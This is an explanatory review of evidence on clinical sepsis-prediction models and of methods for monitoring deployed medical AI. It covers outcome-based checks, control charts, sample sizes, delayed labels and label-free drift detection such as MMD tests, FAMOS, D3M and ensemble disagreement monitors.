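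These figures come from a preprint and are lower than those in the other studies. The 2026 study of four health systems also tested individual scores, with a 12-hour limit, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model, which may explain part of the gap. The preprint also averaged results hour by hour, which removes the advantage a model gets from high scores and sepsis both being most common soon after arrival. A flaw of the hourly method is that it counts a warning nine hours ahead as false, even if the warning would have helped the patient.

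In the same study, the model ranked patients by risk more accurately among those under 34 (AUROC 0.87) than among those over 69 (0.75). Yet at the shared alert threshold of 25, it flagged only 19 of the 54 hospitalisations with sepsis in the younger group (35%), compared with 67% in the older group. Young patients with sepsis usually scored higher than other young patients, but most did not score high enough to trigger an alert. A separate, lower threshold for this group would catch more cases but cause more false alarms. With only 54 cases, the sensitivity in the younger group is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

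### Sepsis alerts and deaths

None of the 2026 evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's original model might. In that study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced the alert. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases a year and 20 patients die. If an alert leads staff to record another 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even if the alert saves no one.

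Better evidence comes from two systems developed at universities. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University. In a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals using TREWS and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than if nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. If prompt confirmation caused this difference, it would save about one in 30 of these patients.

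The TREWS study did not include a comparison with hospitals that lacked the system, so it mainly shows that patients do better when clinicians respond quickly. Clinicians may confirm typical cases at once and hesitate over confusing ones, which can be more dangerous for reasons not in the record. Busy wards may be slower at everything, including confirming alerts. The analysis also left out patients whom TREWS never flagged, so the system's silent failures could not affect the result. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

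COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model from the University of California San Diego, gives no score when a patient is too unlike its training data. In *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023, comparing those treated before and after two emergency departments introduced the model. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier period, a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early treatments rose by five percentage points, which plausibly explains the fall.

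This design avoids the main weakness of the TREWS study because it does not compare patients according to how their own clinicians responded. But it cannot separate the alert's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, and much of the earlier period fell in the pandemic. The range of plausible reductions is also wide, from 0.3 to 3.5 points.

Randomisation would deal with both problems, and one small trial has tried it. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland to usual care with or without an alert from Epic's original model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. A model with a poor AUROC can therefore still be useful if staff respond well to its alerts. The alert also went to a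 pharmacist in the emergency department, who could help get the drug to the patient, so the pharmacist's involvement may have contributed as much to the results as the score.

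## 2021 to 2026: monitoring that compares predictions with outcomes

The Michigan test of Epic's original sepsis model came out three years after the model's release and covered one health system for less than a year. The test could not show a hospital in another state how the model was performing on that hospital's patients, or how it would perform the next winter. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have argued that every one-off test has this limit, and that a hospital should keep comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as it uses a model.

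### From one external test to repeated local ones

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) describe an invented hospital A with a model that predicts which inpatients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model works well there but fails at hospital B, because A has a policy on antibiotic use that B lacks. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using the model. Hospital A needs to know whether the model still works on its own patients, and would have to update it if it dropped the policy.

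Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They give the example of a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but at a new hospital it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Actual deaths there could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A single external test is therefore little guide to how the model will perform at the next hospital.

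In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with "recurring local validation". A hospital would test the model on its own past data, run it silently for a while, adjust it, and repeat the test at regular intervals. They think external validation may not be necessary, especially for models whose inputs include how staff deliver care, such as which tests doctors order. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

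Local tests also have a weakness, because they can miss a model's reliance on patterns specific to one hospital. If a hospital sends all its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the asthma model could pass a local test every year. Zech and colleagues needed X-rays from Indiana to show that their network did worse where its hospital shortcut no longer helped. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a more convincing middle position, that local tests may be enough for a model that stays at one institution, but that a model meant for other institutions also needs external tests.

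Many hospitals would struggle to do either. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not know of a single US health system capable of the necessary validation, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reported that 61% of hospitals in a 2023 survey had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy locally, and that better-resourced hospitals were more likely to do so. Paige Nong, who led the study, said in a press release quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models, which developers may have designed for very different patients. Poorer hospitals may therefore have the greatest need for local testing.

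The review *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural hospitals lack staff, infrastructure and data for this work. People interviewed for Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* suggested that local specialists or central bodies could take it on. That would help with expertise, but a central body cannot make up for a small hospital having too few cases.

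### The monthly check

Suppose a hospital checks its sepsis model every month. It draws a random sample of the patients the model scored, including those who triggered no alert, and retrieves their original scores. Recalculating the scores later would hide failures, because the model would use data added to the record since then. Mrs Dunne's score was 22 at 15:00, but the same software would give a higher score once her blood pressure and lactate were in the record.

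The hospital then waits for the labels, or has clinicians review the notes, and calculates the model's sensitivity for the month, overall and for each important subgroup. To check calibration, it compares the number of events the model predicted with the number that occurred.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal a decline in performance that the AUROC does not show. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by 2011 the model overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.7. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A surgeon who relied on the score could have refused to operate on patients whose risk was much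 lower than predicted.

The AUROC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC dropped from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the original and new patients. The new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk.

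Monthly results also vary by chance. A hospital that ran a separate statistical test every month at the usual 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changed. A *control chart* reduces false alarms by plotting each month's result against a limit that results would rarely cross by chance alone, often three standard deviations from the expected value.

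Suppose the sample contains 40 patients with sepsis each month and the model normally detects 90% of them, so it misses four on average. The alarm limit is then ten misses, and a model that still detects 90% would reach it in about one month in 200. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the chance of an alarm is 27% each month, so the average wait for one is nearly four months.

A *cumulative sum chart* adds up small excesses. The hospital might subtract six from each month's number of misses and keep a running total that never goes below zero. Misses of seven, eight and nine in three successive months give totals of one, three and six. If the alarm were set at six, the chart would detect the decline in the third month, although no single month reached the limit of ten.

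### How many patients a check needs

To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a single test, a hospital can use a standard formula. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of patients with the condition is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs labels for about 3,450 randomly chosen patients to expect 69 cases. Reviewing their notes at ten minutes per set would take 575 hours.

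The formula is slightly optimistic, because misses come in whole numbers. To keep false alarms below 5%, the hospital should act only if there are 12 or more misses out of 69. A model that had fallen to 80% would miss at least that many about 75% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases for an external validation, which would mean labelling 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

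Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that the alarm should go off only when a drop exceeds a tolerance set in advance, based on what matters clinically. This prevents a large hospital from reacting to a trivial change, but it requires many more cases. By the same formula, a hospital that will accept a fall to 85% and wants to detect a fall to 80% needs 342 cases, or 17,100 labelled patients.

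Atypical patients are again the hardest to monitor. If one case in 20 is atypical, a hospital needs 69,000 labelled patients to run the original test on that subgroup alone. A hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year would take about 21 months to reach even the original 3,450. Ten such hospitals pooling their data would take about two months. But if sensitivity fell to 80% at one of them, perhaps because of a broken link to its laboratory, pooled sensitivity would drop by only one percentage point.

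According to *From bedside to bench*, no tool is ever fully validated, and testing one after deployment brings its own challenges, only some of which more labels can solve.

### Missed cases among patients without an alert

If a hospital labels only the patients who trigger an alert, because staff already look at them, it can miss a drop in sensitivity. Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients, 160 of whom have sepsis, and flags 500, including 120 of the 160. Staff check the 500 and find that 24% of the alerts were right. A year later, the model flags only 375 of a similar 10,000 patients, including 90 of the 160 with sepsis, and the ward may welcome having fewer alerts. The share of correct alerts is still 24%, although sensitivity has dropped from 75% to 56%.

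To find the missed cases, someone has to label patients who had no alert. In the first year, a random tenth of the 9,500 unflagged patients would contain about four with sepsis. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 40 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 75%. But with only four cases in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 92%. The hospital could sample more heavily just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are more common. It would still need to include some patients with very low scores, because the model may give an atypical patient with sepsis a score that low.

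The problem is most serious if software replaces the person who would otherwise have noticed the error. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal to let AI report normal chest X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist, which UK law does not yet allow. Radiology departments usually find mistakes by comparing reports, but these X-rays would have no human report to compare with the AI's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal. They think waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

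Such a sample would have to be large. If radiologists found no missed abnormality in 3,000 X-rays, they could rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, a department with 100,000 X-rays labelled normal each year could still be sending up to 100 people home with an abnormality.

### Labels that arrive late

One of the four systems in Kopanitsa's study supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, where labels take two to eight weeks to arrive. It produced 96,000 outputs in no more than two years, which is at least 4,000 a month. If a fault had appeared on 1 March, the organisation would not have had all the March labels until late May. By then the system would have produced more than 11,000 outputs with the fault.

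Using the first labels to arrive would be faster but misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with a disease have an obvious form that doctors confirm within two weeks, and the model detects 57 of them. The other 40 have an unusual form that takes eight weeks to confirm, and the model detects 24. After two weeks the model's sensitivity appears to be 95%, but the final figure is 81%. To avoid this error, the hospital has to wait until nearly all of a month's labels have arrived.

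For urgent conditions such as sepsis, a hospital may use labels from last month's missed cases to fix the model for later patients, but the labels come too late to help the patients whose cases were missed.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Even when outcomes are recorded accurately, comparing them with predictions can give a misleading picture of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of deterioration for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them would deteriorate under usual care. Its alerts lead doctors to treat these patients early, which prevents half of the events. Only 150 patients deteriorate, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem and note that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

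Effective treatment also lowers the model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment and the model flags 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If treatment then prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80, the records show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 with an alert and 20 without, and a sensitivity of 67%. Measured sensitivity falls further as staff respond better to alerts, and would be zero if treatment always worked.

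The hospital could do harm by "correcting" a good model. If it halves all the predicted risks, the 1,000 patients now have a predicted risk of 15%, which is below an alert threshold of 20%. They no longer trigger an alert or get early treatment, and 300 of them deteriorate. This repeats the asthma error, except that the model's own alerts led to the treatment that made the patients look safe. Kopanitsa cites a 2026 report in which an algorithm's success in clinical use created an unforeseen obstacle to retraining it.

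One way to correct for this is to compare predictions with outcomes in flagged patients who were not treated early. Suppose 100 patients have similar records and a predicted risk of 30%, and 20 of them received no early treatment. If six of the 20 deteriorated, the observed rate matches the prediction. Weighting such patients to represent everyone with similar records extends the method to the whole hospital. But doctors may not have treated those 20 early because they looked well, which the record may not show. With six events in 20 patients, the true risk could also be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If every flagged patient is treated early, the method cannot be used.

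A hospital could instead withhold a random share of alerts. This would give a fair comparison, but it is hard to justify withholding a sepsis alert about a patient who may need antibiotics within the hour. A silent trial before launch avoids this problem, though its results become less relevant as patients and practices change.

### Labels extracted from radiology reports

Hospitals already have a written report for most scans, and a language model can read each one and record whether it mentions, for example, a pneumothorax. This could provide thousands of labels without anyone reviewing notes, and would include patients whom the image reader did not flag. But the extracted labels contain errors, and even a low error rate can distort the result when the condition is rare.

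Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and an image reader detects 180 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The language model correctly labels 95% of the positive reports and 99% of the negative ones, so it labels 288 reports positive, made up of 190 real cases and 98 false ones. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the image reader flags 171 of the real cases and about five of the false ones. Its sensitivity then appears to be 61% (176 of 288), when it is actually 90%. A person could correct most of this error with little effort by reading the 288 reports labelled positive and removing the false ones.

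A constant error in the extracted labels would leave the trend visible on a control chart, but the error may change if the supplier updates the language model or radiologists start using a new template. The measured sensitivity will then change even if the image reader has not. Monitoring can also miss the image reader's mistakes if radiologists see its output before they write their reports. Some will accept those mistakes, and the extracted labels will then match the incorrect output.

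Even perfect extraction gives only what the radiologist wrote. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on 52. Reports also often contain uncertain phrases, such as "possible pneumonia", that someone has to decide how to label. In the Mount Sinai data that Zech and colleagues used, this phrase was labelled positive. A hospital that labels it negative will get a different sensitivity from the same reports.

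### Four deployed systems over two years

Few studies have followed several deployed systems closely enough to show what fails first. Kopanitsa compared how each of the four systems performed before deployment, in the first six months of use and afterwards, over 18 to 24 months in total. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time.

| System | Outputs | AUROC before deployment | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
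|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 1,240,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 410,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 96,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 68,000 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds are ten times another's has real odds only about five times as high. The calibration intercept, which should be zero, also fell in all four systems, reaching −0.36 in System A and −0.41 in System B. A negative intercept usually means that predicted risks are too high overall, an error that the slope can miss.

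Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declined earlier and more consistently than AUROC. The evidence is good for Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell clearly in the first six months while their AUROCs hardly moved. It is weaker for System C, whose early slope could have been due to chance. System D fits the pattern poorly because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall. A hospital that monitored only calibration might have underestimated the problem with System D, so it makes sense to track AUROC too.

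The study also looked for warning signs that do not depend on labels. Inputs were increasingly missing or late when the models ran. In Systems A and B, this problem grew most for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and structured fields that depend on staff completing their part of the workflow. Mrs Dunne's score of 22 was calculated without two such inputs, and the software could have recorded that they were missing immediately, days before anyone confirmed her sepsis.

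Missing inputs were associated with a lower calibration slope in every system. In System A, the standardised coefficient (zero means no association) was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Kopanitsa repeated the pooled analysis, leaving out each system in turn, and found that missing, late or unavailable inputs explained an additional 21–28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5–7% for changes in the patients. These input problems appeared before or alongside the decline in performance, so they did not always give advance warning.

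This association does not prove that missing data caused the decline. Each system contributed at most 24 monthly results, and two measures that both drift over two years will often be correlated even if neither affects the other. The pooled analysis adjusted for time, which accounts for a steady trend but not for a sudden change, such as new record software that affects several things at once. All four systems belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa kept their identities confidential, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

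The study did not model the effects of treatment, so treatment may explain part of the decline. Slope and intercept fell most for Systems A and B, whose outputs prompted staff to act on the wards. Early treatment could have caused this by preventing some of the predicted events. But the frequency of the outcomes barely changed, staying between 8.7% and 9.1% for System A and between 6.4% and 7.0% for System B. System A also predicted transfer to intensive care, which its warnings could cause as well as prevent.

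## 2021 to 2026: monitoring without confirmed outcomes

A hospital that cannot wait weeks for labels can look for signs of failure in a model's inputs and outputs alone, which is called *label-free monitoring*. This method misses failures that don't change the inputs or outputs. Suppose hospitals A and B each run the same sepsis model on 1,000 patients, and the two sets of records are identical. The model flags the same 100 records at both. At A, those 100 include 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%. B treats many people who take drugs that suppress the immune system, but its records don't list those drugs. Sepsis at B often occurs with nearly normal readings, so the 100 include only 10 of its 50 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 20%.

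A monitoring program that receives only inputs and outputs gets the same data from both hospitals, so it must raise an alarm at both or at neither. Real hospitals never have identical records, but the argument holds if their records follow the same distribution. An alarm at B is then as likely as a false alarm at A, so a method with a 5% false-alarm rate detects B's failure 5% of the time. In the notation of Guan and colleagues, where X stands for the inputs and Y for the diagnosis, P(X) is the same at both hospitals but P(Y | X) differs. This is a pure concept shift, and no label-free method can detect it better than chance.

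Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about how failures show up in the data:

| Method | What it examines | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input-shift test | Whether recent inputs differ from earlier ones | Harmful changes alter the inputs |
| Confidence-based estimation | How confident the model is | Confidence is as good a guide to correctness in new patients as in earlier ones |
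| Disagreement between models | Whether other models give the same output | The inputs still imply the same diagnoses, and the models make different mistakes |
| Abstention | Whether a patient resembles those in the training data | The model is reliable for patients who do |

### Tests for a change in the inputs

An input-shift test compares a recent batch of patients with an earlier one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried three versions on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. One version summarised each image as 512 numbers, another used a diagnostic network's predictions for 14 findings, and the third combined the two.

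All three then measured how alike the images were, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 0.08. To check whether chance could explain this result, the program pools the images, splits them at random into two batches and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If 19 of the random splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the program raises an alarm.

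The combined test detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, with some delay, while the diagnostic network's average AUROC hardly changed. The alarm therefore doesn't show that the network had become less accurate. The stable AUROC isn't conclusive evidence that accuracy held, either, because a program extracted the labels from radiology reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can also distort automatic labels.

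In other experiments, the team changed the mix of patients artificially. In batches of 4,000 images, the combined test detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the new batch, but patients over 65 had to replace 30% before it did. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, but because of it a hospital could miss an increase in older patients that it would have noticed in younger ones. The test was also less sensitive with smaller batches. Adding men produced an alarm at 40% in batches of 4,000, but not even at 50% in batches of 500, and a small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

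Input-shift tests can also support monitoring that uses labels, by showing when the labelled sample needs adjusting. Suppose nine in ten of a hospital's patients with a disease are men, so each month the hospital labels a sample of 90 men and ten women who have the disease. The model detects 90% of cases in men and 60% in women, which gives a sensitivity of 87%. If women later make up nine in ten of these patients, the true sensitivity falls to 63%, but the hospital will still measure 87% until it notices the change and adjusts its sample.

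Some changes to a model's inputs don't affect its output. If the output depends only on the sum of two numbers, for example, raising one by five and lowering the other by five leaves the output the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two public networks that represent each chest X-ray internally as 1,024 numbers, and altered those numbers without changing any output. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and a test on the outputs raised none.

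The team also applied 30 changes to the images, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast at three strengths. The test on the internal numbers detected 97% of these and the test on the outputs detected 52%. With unchanged images, each test gave one or two false alarms in 30 trials per network. The test on the internal numbers is clearly better by the usual measures of detection and false alarms, but a hospital that treated each of its alarms as a fault in the model would investigate many harmless changes.

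Both networks had AUROCs below the 0.75 that the team had required in advance, at 0.73 and 0.71. Two other networks that scored above 0.76 gave the same result for changes that didn't affect the outputs, so poor network performance is unlikely to explain that result. Simulated changes can't show how often real changes of scanner or patients are harmless.

### The FAMOS study at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that monitors inputs, outputs and clinicians' responses together. The system is federated, which means the X-rays stay at each hospital and only summary results leave. The team ran two commercial products on 898 old chest X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Results reached the monitoring screen in 20 seconds on average.

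The input check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality issues, such as poor positioning or an implant, although their breakdown uses a total of 66 images instead of 78. The number flagged is weak evidence of image quality, because the team set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so about one in ten would exceed it even if every X-ray were excellent. The team also did not count quality problems among the other 820 images, so the share of problems that the check missed is unknown.

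FAMOS monitored the outputs with a cumulative sum chart adjusted for age and sex. In the standard version for detecting a doubling of the odds of a positive output, each positive output adds ln[2/(1 + p)] to the total and each negative one adds ln[1/(1 + p)], where p is the expected probability of a positive output. If p is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10, so the total climbs if the product starts reporting the finding too often.

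Most findings stayed stable. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often. Some of these four signals may be due to chance, because the team allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for each chart and did not correct for the number of charts.

FAMOS also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Acceptance was steady at one trust. At the other, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to 83%, although no single reader crossed the control limit. The readers there might have been trusting the AI too much, or might have learned when it was right. Because the study had no confirmed diagnoses, it was impossible to tell which, or whether any of the other signals reflected a real error.

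The study shows that such a system can run inside hospitals. But the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the team lost the second trust's input and output results because it extracted the data too late. The lead and senior researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A model's confidence scores can be used to estimate its accuracy, which is more useful than an alarm that something has changed. If the scores are well calibrated, the simplest estimate is their average. For example, if the average confidence on 1,000 images is 92%, about 920 of the findings should be right. But calibration often declines after deployment, as it did in all four systems that Kopanitsa followed.

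The threshold method that Garg and colleagues proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) doesn't need calibrated scores. It uses labelled cases from before deployment to find a confidence threshold t such that

share of cases with confidence above t = share of cases the model got right.

The estimated accuracy on new, unlabelled patients is then the share for whom the model's confidence is above the same threshold. Suppose the model was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled images, and its confidence was above 0.7 on 900 of the 1,000. It was right on 860 of the images above the threshold and wrong on 40. Of the 100 below it, the model was right on 40 and wrong on 60. The number of wrong findings above the threshold equals the number of right ones below it, so the share above the threshold equals the accuracy, which is 90%.

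At a new hospital, the network's confidence is above 0.7 for 800 of 1,000 images, so its estimated accuracy is 80%. This is correct if the two kinds of mistake still cancel out, for example with 60 wrong findings above the threshold and 60 right ones below it. But if a different scanner makes the network confidently wrong, 900 images might be above the threshold, with 250 of those findings wrong. If 40 of the 100 findings below the threshold are right, the estimate is 90% but the true accuracy is 69% (650 + 40 out of 1,000). The confidence scores alone would not reveal the problem.

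Badea and colleagues found that how well changes in outputs predicted harm depended on the definition of harm. When harm meant a rise in the mean squared error of the predicted risks, the change in the average prediction was the best predictor. Its estimates were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for a simple guess based on the average harm from other image changes. Neither measure of the network's internal numbers clearly beat that guess. When harm meant a loss of AUROC, the change in the average prediction did 63% worse than the guess, and a measure of the internal numbers did best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses what to monitor.

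An estimate of 80% accuracy means that about one output in five is wrong, but it doesn't identify which patients' outputs are wrong. Badea and colleagues also trained programs to predict the size of the error on each image from the network's outputs and its uncertainty. These programs explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They were trained on only 2,000 images, so training on more might improve them, but the result suggests that confidence is a much weaker guide to the error in one patient's output than to the average error over thousands.

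### Disagreement between versions of a model

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network with equal scores on familiar data could behave differently on unfamiliar data. Disagreement between such copies can therefore serve as a warning. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) that does this in three steps:

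1. Train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient, from which the program can draw many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Take a batch of familiar patients, draw K sets of predictions and calculate how often each set differs from the main model. Record the largest of these K disagreement rates. Repeat this for many familiar batches to find the normal range.
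3. Do the same for each new batch of patients, and raise an alarm if its largest disagreement rate is above, say, 90% of the rates for familiar batches.

Suppose in nine out of ten familiar batches of 50 patients, the most different set of predictions disagrees with the main model on at most eight patients. If it disagrees on 13 in a new batch, the program raises an alarm. By design, about 10% of familiar batches will also trigger an alarm.

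Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records and on microscope images of lymph nodes. In each test, they applied a model to hospitals where it was known to do worse. The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the problem. Detectron, an older method, trains new models to make different predictions from the original. The two-sample test is an input-shift test that trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones.

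| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients | Lymph nodes, 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Two-sample test | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |

No method was best in every test. D3M did very well on the lymph node data, but in the heart records it missed 31% of batches even with 50 patients per batch, and its results varied widely between runs. Its main practical advantage over Detectron is that, after deployment, it doesn't need the original training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to share.

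The team also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods. These results suggest that D3M can ignore some harmless changes, which Badea and colleagues' test on internal numbers could not do.

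D3M's mathematical guarantees assume no concept shift, so it can't detect the failure at hospital B. Nguyen and colleagues also describe how it can fail without concept shift. If the main model is poorly trained, other plausible models may already disagree with it more on familiar patients than on new ones. The chance of detecting a real decline is then about as low as the false-alarm rate. D3M's versions also differ only in the last layer of the network, so none of them can use a sign of disease that the earlier layers do not pick up.

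### Checking one scan at a time

D3M produces one result for a whole batch of patients. At Stanford University, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to check each output as it appeared, which is harder but could help the patient being scanned. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes their monitor for AI products that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The monitor consists of five networks of different designs, called submodels, which the team trained on up to 18,370 scans. Each submodel reads the same scan as the product, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product's output. It needs no access to the product's internal workings, which companies usually keep secret.

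The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans with a product that the FDA had cleared:

| Product's output | All five submodels agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

For 77% of the product's wrong outputs, at least one of the five submodels disagreed. But submodels often disagreed with correct outputs too, so only 35% of the outputs with any disagreement were wrong. When all five agreed with the product, the output was still wrong in one scan in 12.

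To limit warnings, Fang and colleagues set stricter rules. If the product reported a bleed, the monitor warned when no more than two of the five submodels agreed with the product. If the product reported no bleed, the monitor warned only when all five disagreed with it. The team then estimated results for different rates of bleeding, assuming that radiologists would correct every wrong output that triggered a warning. The gains below are relative to the product's accuracy without the monitor.

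| Share of scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: false alarms | Gain in accuracy | Product reports no bleed: false alarms | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.89% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 0.45% | 11% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

The monitor was most useful for correcting false reports of bleeding. For missed bleeds, which are usually more dangerous, the gain was small when bleeding was rare, and it didn't seem to justify the number of false alarms. However, accuracy understates the value of warnings about missed bleeds because it counts a missed bleed and a false report as equal errors.

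All five submodels shared 138 wrong outputs, which mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. The published counts seem to be grouped by the product's output, since only that grouping fits the accuracy figures given for lower frequencies of bleeding. If so, 117 of the 138 were missed bleeds. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because the training data under-represented some groups or did not match the test patients.

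### Abstention

The sepsis model COMPOSER, whose effect on deaths was promising but uncertain, compares each new patient record with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the record is too unlike the stored examples, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" and gives no risk score (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

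The comparison uses conformal prediction. In its usual form, the program calculates how unusual the new record is and counts the stored examples that are at least as unusual. If four of 999 are, the result is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A hospital that rejects records with results below 0.01 would reject this one. It would also reject about 1% of records like the stored examples.

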